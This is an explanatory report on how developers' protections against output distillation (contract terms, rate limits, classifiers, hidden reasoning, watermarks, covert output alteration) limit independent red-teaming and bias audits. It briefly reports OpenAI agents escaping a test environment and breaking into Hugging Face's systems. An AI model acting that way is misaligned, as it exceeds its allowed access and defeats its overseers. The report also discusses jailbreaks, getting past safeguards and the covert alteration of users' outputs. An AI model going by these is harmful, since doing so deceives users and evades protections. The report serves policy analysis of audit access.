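# How Protecting AI Model Outputs Affects Independent Safety Audits

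## What are output protections, and what does an independent auditor need?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable language models on their own servers. Customers pay to send text to a model and get text back, which is called the output. They never receive the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Developers restrict outputs because rivals can use them to copy the model and criminals can use them for fraud or more serious crimes. An output protection is any technical, contractual or legal measure a developer uses to limit the collection, study or reuse of its model's outputs.

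Independent audits also depend on outputs. In these audits, people whom the developer neither employs nor controls test a model and are free to publish their findings. They look for problems such as discrimination, deception, leaks of private data and help with weapons. They send many unusual requests and keep the answers, much as someone trying to copy the model would.

"Audit" also has a broader meaning. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use it for a systematic examination of a whole organization, including its records and claims. They want auditors to see non-public information, and they note that most outside assessment today relies on public information and public products. Red-teaming is narrower and means testing a model by trying to make it behave badly. The term comes from computer security, where a red team has permission to imitate an attacker.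 In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out that people who red-team a released AI model may not have that permission.

### The path of a request

A user first opens an account and accepts the terms of service. These terms usually list forbidden uses and include an anti-distillation clause, which forbids using outputs to train or develop other models, usually competing ones. The developer may also check who the user is. For instance, a respondent in the OpenAI developer-forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* says that summaries of GPT-5 models' reasoning require a verified organization.

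Auditors usually write programs that send requests to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software use another. Developers set rate limits, which cap how many requests or how much text an account may send or receive in a given time. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The lowest standard limits in Anthropic's *Rate limits* documentation are 4,000 requests and 100,000 output tokens a minute for the Claude Fable models, though new accounts may start lower. The entry-level "Start" tier also has a spending cap of $500 a month. Anthropic says the limits are meant to prevent misuse and manage capacity, so not every rate limit exists to protect outputs.

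A classifier, a separate model that screens text, may then inspect the request. If it flags the request, the system can block it or send it to a weaker model (called fallback). Otherwise the requested model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one, so the same question can get different answers. A developer can adjust this draw to leave a watermark, a statistical pattern that someone with the key can later detect. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes watermarking as a way to identify models after they have been trained on the marked text. Another classifier may check the finished answer before the user sees it.

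Many models also write a reasoning trace, the text in which they work towards an answer, but developers often hide it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation, API users never receive the raw trace. They can request a summary written by a different model, but recent models return no readable reasoning by default. Users still pay for the hidden tokens. Users who try to get the reasoning in the answer itself may receive a refusal, which the API labels "reasoning_extraction".

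Anthropic does send the user an encrypted copy of the trace, which the user returns with the next message so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* page describes a newer rule for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, under which the API rejects a conversation if the user has edited the messages that came before the trace. The company says that distillers used such edits to make the model print its reasoning, and acknowledges that editing has legitimate uses. One of them is a common audit technique, in which an auditor changes a patient's name or sex in an earlier message, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the advice changes. Under the new rule, the auditor can't make that edit and keep the original trace. The auditor can either have the trace dropped, so that the model answers without it, or rerun the conversation from the beginning, which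 changes the trace as well.

Once the user has the text, only the contract and the law can restrict what happens to it. A developer might claim to own the output, or argue that the user broke an anti-hacking law to get it.

### Distillation

The copying that developers most want to stop is distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Suppose a company wants a small, cheap model that answers legal questions about as well as an expensive hosted one. It writes 100,000 questions, sends them to the teacher through the API, and saves each answer beside its question. It then adjusts the student's weights until the student finds the teacher's answers likely. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the quantity that this training minimizes, here in slightly simplified notation:

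$$L(S) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \log P_S\left(r_{i,t} \mid q_i,\, r_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs (100,000 in the example), *q* is a question, and *r* is the teacher's answer, a sequence of tokens. *P* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. The sum shrinks as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's answers, and computing it doesn't require access to the teacher's internals.

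The example is modest by API standards. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the whole set is 50 million tokens, and a single account could collect it in a little over eight hours at 100,000 tokens a minute. The $500 spending cap would prevent this only if output cost more than $10 per million tokens. Distillers who want far more spread the work over many accounts, and Anthropic describes campaigns with thousands of fake accounts.

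A richer form of distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher sampled. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) notes that developers of proprietary models often withhold these probabilities, which leaves copyists with only the text. Auditors who don't have the probabilities can't use them to calculate how likely a harmful answer is, so they have to sample many answers and count the harmful ones.

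Technical defenses work at different stages. According to *Watermark Basins* (2026), a developer can restrict what the API returns, watch for suspicious query patterns, or make outputs less useful for training, while watermark detection works only after someone has trained a student model. Making outputs less useful can involve deceiving users. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes altering the answers sent to users whom a detector has flagged as malicious, without telling them, because a refusal or a ban would tip them off. The paper assumes that such a detector exists and does not address its accuracy. That accuracy is the main concern for auditors, because someone who sends thousands of systematic prompts could easily be flagged by mistake.

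### Who the outside testers are

Outside testers are hired by the developer, are admitted to an access program, or use the model as ordinary account holders. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers four tests of independence: whether evaluators can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue from one model release to the next, and attack the model without risking their own access.

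Testers hired by developers tend to get the most access but have the least say over their work. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, says in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that developers commission these testers to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement in-house expertise. But Brundage and colleagues observe that when the work involves non-public information, the developer can strongly influence its timing, its scope and what gets published. Testers also often have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

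An investigation on a developer's premises can be even more restricted, whoever pays for it. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

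In an access program, researchers apply for free credits or deeper access and pursue their own projects, but the developer still decides who gets in. Longpre and colleagues describe applications that went unanswered and a strong impression that knowing someone at the company helped. Their evidence is informal, drawn from conversations among researchers who already did this work, and dates from 2024. Regardless of that evidence, credits that a provider can withdraw give an evaluator only partial control, which is how Adan and colleagues score them.

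A tester with an ordinary account pays the normal price, chooses the questions and doesn't have to report to the developer. This is the most independent of the three positions for choosing what to test. It does badly on the last of the four tests because the contract forbids many of the requests a red-teamer needs to make, and the developer can close the account.

Independence therefore comes in degrees and depends on more than who pays the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades control over the auditor on a four-step scale. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, then by a separate firm that the audited company pays. The top grade requires that someone else appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access. A university team with an ordinary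 account meets the payment condition but has no enforceable right of access. A hired firm counts as independent in the sense used above only if its contract gives it control over its findings and the decision to publish them.

### What an audit needs

An auditor needs **enough queries** to estimate rates, because a model samples its answers. Suppose a model refuses about a tenth of all requests, and an auditor wants to know whether it refuses one group of users more often than another. Measuring that gap to within one percentage point, at 95 percent confidence, takes about 6,900 requests per group. Ten groups take 69,000, which is not far below the distiller's 100,000. Goyal and colleagues tested the value of queries on 1,650 small classifiers with known fairness gaps (differences between a model's average predictions for two groups). With a reasonably large analysis tool, raising the number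 of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Auditors need **stable, identifiable versions** of a model. Developers update and retire hosted models, and a finding about one version may not hold for the next. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A second team can check a result only if the same model is still available and both teams know which model answered. Fallback makes it harder to know which model answered.

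**Unaltered outputs.** In another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction detected the swap no better than chance, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power they had. Detection improved only when they could see internal values. The experiment shows that collecting more outputs does not make up for altered ones, although the result does not apply directly to chatbots, because a paragraph of text reveals more than a yes or a no.

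**Auditors need freedom to probe forbidden behavior.** To find out whether a model will help with a phishing campaign, an auditor has to ask it to. Longpre and colleagues found that leading developers' terms prohibited much of this work, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

**Freedom to store and publish results.** Other researchers need the transcripts to check a finding, and auditors may also need to train on them. To build a lie detector, Goyal and colleagues trained small networks on up to 3,000 transcripts from each of four language models whose weights anyone can download. With a hosted model, the same study would require training on the model's outputs, which the company's contract may restrict.

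The table shows where each protection meets these needs. A dash means no direct effect.

| Protection | Enough queries | Stable, identifiable versions | Unaltered outputs | Freedom to probe | Freedom to store and publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Suspension ends the sample | – | – | Forbid many red-team requests | May bar training on saved outputs |
| Account checks | New accounts may get lower limits | – | May withhold reasoning summaries | Tie each probe to a named party | – |
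| Rate limits and spending caps | Cap the sample size | A slow audit may outlast the version | – | Fewer attempts at a jailbreak | – |
| Classifiers and fallback | Blocked requests yield no answer | A different model may reply | A block replaces the model's answer | Stop the probe | – |
| Hidden reasoning | – | – | A summary, or nothing, replaces the trace | The system may refuse requests for the trace | No raw trace to share |
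| Watermarks | – | – | May shift word choice | – | The developer can recognize published text |
| Covert alteration (proposed) | Spoils part of the sample | – | The user gets doctored text | Probing may trigger the flag | Published results may be wrong |
| Legal claims over outputs or access | – | – | – | Risk of a suit for bypassing safeguards | Risk of a suit for copying |

### Levels of access

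How much an auditor can learn also depends on the auditor's level of access to the system. The usual terms for these levels come from software testing, and most later work on AI audits builds on the form they take in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024).

With black-box access, an auditor writes inputs and studies the outputs. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or some of the activations (the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer). White-box access covers the whole model, including the weights, and lets the auditor fine-tune it (train it further). Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses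 the terms slightly differently. Its gray-box investigator has the logs and prompts of a deployed system but no access to the model's internals.

Each level permits different tests. A black-box auditor can run question sets, write attacks by hand and try attacks that worked on other models. To study the network's internal representations, or to fine-tune a model and see whether a suppressed ability comes back, an auditor needs white-box access or a close substitute, in which the auditor runs these procedures on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor who suspects that a model panders to conservatives or liberals can only collect examples. A white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal state represents the user's politics. If it does not,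 that is much better evidence of good behavior than any number of transcripts that show no pandering.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that the results it produces are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is compatible with the view that black-box access is insufficient, since a minimum may not be enough. But the results are sure to reflect practice only if the auditor receives the same outputs as other users, and covertly altering outputs would break that condition.

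Black-box access covers a wide range. Charnock and colleagues include raw reasoning traces, a version of the model without refusal training, and the ability to switch off the classifiers, all of which a developer can grant to chosen evaluators before release. An ordinary account provides none of these. Charnock and colleagues treat testing of the public product as a separate, lower level of access, where safeguards can hide the model's capabilities and rate limits may keep results from reaching statistical significance. When a request fails, the tester often cannot tell whether a filter blocked it, the model refused, or the interface cut off the answer.

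## Why do developers protect outputs, and does the protection serve safety?

Developers give two main reasons for stopping distillation. It lets rivals benefit from expensive research without paying for it, and it can put dangerous abilities into models that lack safeguards. Much of the public evidence dates from 2026, when American companies began to describe the copying in detail.

### The 2026 campaigns

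In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and it says the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large pools of false accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

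Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against that company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

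Many of the prompts looked harmless. A typical one told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic says the prompts stood out because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. It lists the hallmarks as huge volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that is valuable for training. A bias audit that sends 69,000 nearly identical requests, changing only the names, has the same volume and repetition, and differs only in its content and the accounts behind it. Auditors who study a model's reasoning are more likely to be flagged by mistake, because Anthropic also looks for prompts that ask the model to write out its reasoning.

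The numbers grew quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

| Company | February account | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
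| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | – | no count |

These figures don't measure how many training examples the companies collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers, while collecting exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already gathered. But SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers, and such purchases don't show up as a company's own traffic.

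Other American developers make similar claims. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs and had found new ways around OpenAI's defenses, according to a memo that Bloomberg obtained and the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to draw out Gemini's reasoning.

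### What outsiders can check

Almost all of this evidence comes from private logs held by companies that compete with those they accuse. The accounts are specific, though, and several rival developers report the same kind of activity. There is also public evidence, since some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude in their outputs. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, attributes this to training on Claude's text. The behavior is evidence that Claude's text reached the training data, but it doesn't show how the text got there or how much it helped.

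The US government's claims are harder to assess. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "we have information" that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). CyberScoop noted that he did not say how the government knew. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced K3 much. Anthropic's September report says the customer requests Moonshot relayed went mostly to Opus, an older line of models. The only attempt to distill Fable that the report describes was by Zhipu.

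Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), agree with Kratsios in a September advisory on the Chinese campaigns, calling distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. But part of their account can't be right as written. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. Both of those American models came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 at the start of that year. The agencies may have good intelligence behind the broader claim, but readers can't tell whether they do.

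### The safety argument

If the companies are right about who did the copying, the argument that it endangers the public is that a student model picks up much of its teacher's capability but not its safeguards. The student's developer may then publish the weights, which would let anyone run the model outside any company's control.

Anthropic makes the strongest version of the claim about capability. Nearly every task depends on general reasoning, so a distiller who collects only answers about coding may also get a model that is better at biology or hacking. Anthropic says its research found that distilled models can help with dangerous biological and cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. If so, a developer has a safety reason to protect its ordinary outputs as well as its dangerous ones. The research finding is probably the most important factual claim in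 the dispute, but Anthropic reports it without figures or a description of the experiments.

Lambert doubts that the copying explains much of the Chinese companies' progress. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to the February accusations, he called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, the open model Olmo 3, which he worked on, used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Moonshot's and MiniMax's totals are enough to improve a model noticeably, but he still didn't consider distillation a crucial factor.

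Lambert's main reason is that the best models now also need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. A teacher's answers can't replace the model's own attempts. Distillation gives a model a good start in a new field, but he expects its contribution to final performance to keep shrinking. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise calls it helpful but far from the main driver of progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would temporarily set back some companies, especially smaller independent ones.

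The September figures weaken part of this case. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they alone would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly ten times his February estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax combined. His point about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the volume. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) also provides a suggestive counterexample. ByteDance reportedly forbade distillation, and several smaller rivals that Anthropic has accused of it then overtook ByteDance. But companies differ in many other ways, so one case can't isolate the effect of distillation.

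*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides more direct evidence about danger. The British and American government testing institutes asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known software flaws. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so answers to them would be scarce in any training set built from Claude's outputs.

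That fits poorly with Anthropic's claim that dangerous skills come with general reasoning. It doesn't refute the claim, since K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, and K3 may be weak at hacking for unrelated reasons. But if The Decoder's explanation is correct, that weakness is due to classifiers that block dangerous requests, not to measures against collecting outputs in bulk. Anthropic reports that Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because of the cyber safeguards, and turned to models it thought were less protected.

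### Do safeguards carry over?

Safeguards such as classifiers stay on the developer's servers, so a student model trained on another model's answers doesn't acquire them. But the original model itself produces refusals, so a student could in principle learn to refuse from examples.

Experiments suggest that training a student model on a teacher model's answers usually makes the student less safe unless someone works to prevent it. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) started with students that already refused harmful requests and trained them on a teacher's answers to harmless ones. The students became more useful but also more willing to help with harm. The experiments used only general instructions and LoRA, a light form of training, so the size of the effect may differ in a full-scale copy. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation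 for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tried to make students safer by training them on the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks worked on the teacher only 3.1 percent of the time, yet the students became less safe. The paper's tentative explanation is that students magnify a teacher's small flaws and forget their earlier safety training.

Other results are more mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained ones. In one test of private data extraction, the leak rate fell from 96.5 to 49.7 percent, but the distilled models refused 32 percent of harmless moral questions, up from 0.5 percent. *SafeSteer* (2026) deliberately passed safety behavior to students from a teacher that the experimenters had steered internally to refuse almost everything. The students did not learn to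 refuse harmless requests. An API customer can't steer a teacher that way, but a company that copies a model can still add its own safety training.

In February, Anthropic wrote that copied models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and in September it wrote that the safeguards "do not transfer". The experiments fit the February wording better. They also show that safeguards can weaken without anyone intending it, whereas the White House, in an April memo quoted by ASIS International, said distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip" security protocols. There is fairly little evidence of either, partly because researchers who evaluate distilled models usually measure task performance rather than safety, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) observes.

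The accused companies' released models do have weaker safeguards than American models, though they have some. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the American institute, found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking questions, even with a public jailbreak. The model never refused to develop working exploits when the task was not worded maliciously, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did. *Security Stress Test*, by Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but its safeguards failed almost completely under simple adversarial testing.

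Neither study shows that distillation is the cause. A company may simply spend little on safety. If Lambert is right that data from Claude contributed next to nothing to DeepSeek V4, the brittle safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro must have some other cause. To separate the effect of distillation from that of low safety spending, researchers would need to compare models from the same developer, trained with and without a teacher's outputs.

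### Open release

The danger of open release is the best-established part of the argument. GLM-5.2's weights are public, and Callahan (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* that K3's weights were released in late July. Developers cannot recall copies of released weights, and CAISI points out that people who run an open model themselves can remove its refusals, however well those refusals resist clever prompts.

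But this is true of every open model, whether or not its developer copied anyone. The safety case for protecting outputs depends on how much danger distillation adds. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that nobody knows, and proposes that CAISI find out whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether existing open models already offer the same help. Until then, Sokhansanj argues, policy should target fraudulent access and not create new property rights in outputs.

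### The commercial motive

Developers would want to stop distillation even if it posed no danger to the public. Moonshot's Kimi is cheaper than its American rivals, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that American companies were increasingly choosing such alternatives. Google Threat Intelligence Group treats extraction as theft of intellectual property, and says the risk falls mainly on developers and service providers rather than average users. Anthropic puts more weight on national security, but in its February account it also complains that distillers acquire capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

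Critics add that the developers did much the same thing themselves. Sokhansanj notes that they trained their models on other people's work and benefited from open-source software and published research. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds models, testified in court that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Lambert argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the term "distillation attacks" will damage the reputation of an ordinary technique that academic research relies on.

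These replies give good reason to doubt that developers deserve a right to stop others from learning from their models. But they don't show that the copies are safe, and a company can protect both the public and its revenue. The motive matters most where the two aims require different rules. Commercial protection covers any output a competitor might want, from any user who might pass it on. A rule designed only for safety could focus on dangerous subjects and exempt people who test models for harm, unless Anthropic's unpublished finding about general reasoning proves correct. Even then, a transcript kept to document a failure poses much less risk than millions of transcripts collected to train a rival.

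### Tighter checks on researchers

The campaigns have already changed how outside researchers get access. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often. It did not say how many false accounts had come through each route, or how many genuine researchers the new checks delayed or turned away. Its September description of how distillers gain access mentions proxy services, false identities and stolen credentials, but not research programs. By then Anthropic could also demand proof of identity from accounts that showed signs of abuse, and it banned those that failed to provide it.

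University groups and independent security researchers are the most likely to use these routes for an audit. Some may also look suspicious once they have access. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, as an auditor with a new account and a short deadline might. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the responses sent to suspected distillers. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts "researchers" among those it has caught trying to extract its models, so an academic affiliation does not guarantee trust.

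Verification could help auditors if developers used it to exempt known researchers from anti-distillation measures. But it would also let developers identify which requests belong to an audit, and auditors may need to hide that to see what ordinary users see.

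## What do terms of service forbid, and how are they enforced against researchers?

An independent auditor with an ordinary account accepts the same terms of service as any other customer. A separate document, the usage policy, often lists the forbidden uses. Longpre and colleagues explain that breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, which allows the developer to close the account or take legal action. Courts may not enforce every clause, but the developer can close an account without going to court.

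### The terms in force in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one usage policy for everybody and separate contracts for app users and API customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) apply to all its services, its *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals who use ChatGPT, and its Services Agreement covers the API. A new version of the Services Agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to such documents. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to all its users, its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover the Claude app, and its Commercial Terms cover the API. The table compares the clauses most likely to affect an audit.

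| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Usage policies, November 20, 2026; Terms of Use, January 1, 2026; Services Agreement, 2025 version | Usage Policy, November 12, 2026; Consumer Terms, October 8, 2025; Commercial Terms, June 17, 2025 |
| Bypassing safeguards | Bans "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" | Bans jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization" |
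| Prohibited content | Weapons, fraud, malicious hacking, promotion of self-harm and more | A similar list, plus disinformation and sexually explicit content |
| Reverse engineering | Bans attempts to discover "underlying components"; the API contract adds "model extraction" | Bans it in both the app and the API |
| Automated extraction | Banned in ChatGPT; API customers may extract data only as the service permits | App users may not scrape, or run scripts without an API key |
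| Competing models | No use of outputs to help train substitutes for OpenAI's models | No training of any AI model on outputs without authorization |
| Suspension | When OpenAI finds a breach or a risk of harm; users can appeal | When Anthropic suspects a violation; app access can end "at any time without notice"; users can appeal |
| Research exception | Allows research and "model evaluation and benchmarking" within its other rules; case-by-case exceptions for "specific partners" | Prior authorization; separate programs for cybersecurity and life sciences |

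OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't define the phrase, which could describe an independent audit. It appears in a list of harms to other people that includes breaking into their systems, so OpenAI may have meant customers who use ChatGPT to probe someone else's website without permission. But the next item, "circumventing our safeguards", suggests that OpenAI meant tests of its own models. A cautious researcher therefore can't tell which safety evaluations are permitted. The ban is at least a year old, since OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) already contained it.

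Under new rules on training, OpenAI forbids customers to use its outputs as labels, scores or training examples for models meant to replace its own. It cites the safety argument about distillation as its reason. The ban also covers outputs from an evaluation if someone later uses or supplies them for training. The wording leaves it unclear whether an auditor who published transcripts would be responsible if a rival trained on them.

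The limits on automation matter most to auditors who want to test consumer apps. They can script thousands of requests to the API, but OpenAI's terms, including its *Europe Terms of Use*, ban automatic extraction of outputs from ChatGPT. Anthropic has a similar rule for the Claude app. An auditor who follows these rules has to check by hand whether the app behaves differently from the API, which isn't practical for a bias audit with 69,000 requests.

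App users must also avoid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". A company could read that to cover almost any damaging audit. Users agree to cover Anthropic's costs, including lawyers' fees, if they break the terms or are alleged to have done so. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, OpenAI and its API customers generally can't recover indirect losses, such as lost profits, from each other, but a customer who breaks the restrictions on use loses this protection.

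Some clauses make it hard to keep a test secret. Anthropic may train its models on app conversations it has flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training. If an auditor's questions end up in the training data, the next model might pass the test without being any safer. API customers get more protection, but Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to keep and review everything sent to models it designates as "Covered Models", despite any promises elsewhere to delete data.

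The terms of other developers are less detailed. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of five companies as they stood in November 2025. They started with Anthropic's, which were the longest, and checked the others clause by clause. The table lists some of the categories they found. A dash means they did not find that category in the company's terms.

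| Forbidden use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incitement to violence or hate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful content such as bullying or promotion of suicide | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Misinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Sexually explicit content | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Compromising computer systems | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
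| Weapons development | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |

Testing a subject marked with a dash may still break the terms, because all five companies prohibit platform abuse, which often includes getting past a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit red-teaming. Vague terms may be worse for auditors than long ones, because they leave more to the company's judgment. Google's rules are also hard to find, since a Gemini user may have to consult the Gemini API terms, Google's general API terms and a separate policy on generative AI. A researcher would have to handle a dispute with xAI in Texas and one with DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

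### How a rule against abuse catches an audit

Suppose a researcher suspects that a chatbot's fraud filter works in English but not in Zulu. She writes 200 requests for phishing emails, translates them, and sends both versions through the API. The model might respond in Zulu with something useless, so counting refusals isn't enough. To show that the filter fails, she has to obtain working phishing emails and keep them as evidence, though she never sends them to anyone.

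Anthropic forbids generating content "for fraudulent activities". That arguably doesn't apply to a researcher who requests such content only as an experiment, since she isn't planning a fraud. But Anthropic's ban on intentionally bypassing guardrails doesn't mention the user's purpose. One of the methods it lists is "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", and her whole experiment consists of such instructions. OpenAI's ban on circumventing safeguards doesn't mention purpose either.

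If Anthropic closes the researcher's account halfway through the test, its terms also forbid her from finishing on a colleague's account or spreading requests over several accounts to avoid detection. OpenAI's new training rule appears to forbid her from giving the Zulu failures to another chatbot company to train its model to refuse such requests, if that model competes with OpenAI's.

If she asks for permission first, the company decides whether anyone tests its filter, which fails the first of Adan and colleagues' tests of independence. Anthropic's exemption for security research doesn't help her, because it covers computer systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. Its special programs for cybersecurity and life sciences don't help either. They give approved users adjusted safeguards, so a participant may no longer see what the public sees.

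A bias audit that asks ordinary medical questions and changes only the patient's name is much less likely to violate the terms, because it doesn't bypass safeguards or ask for forbidden content. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing might still apply if bias counts as a safety problem.

### The 2024 review of seven developers

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers for one system each: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2, Inflection-1, Meta's Llama 2, Midjourney's image generator and Cohere's Command. They recorded whether each company offered a public API, access to more than the final outputs, and a program for researchers. For legal protection, they looked for bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) and safe harbors (promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers). They also checked whether each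 company disclosed how it enforced its policy, justified enforcement actions to users, and let them appeal.

Only Google and Inflection offered users any justification for enforcement. The review found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts, and left out jailbreaks and harmful outputs. Anthropic and Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper, although the paper still describes the scope as unclear.

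A written policy doesn't show how a company behaves. For example, the review credits Midjourney with an appeals process, but the paper also cites a case in which researchers testing Midjourney lost their accounts without a chance to appeal.

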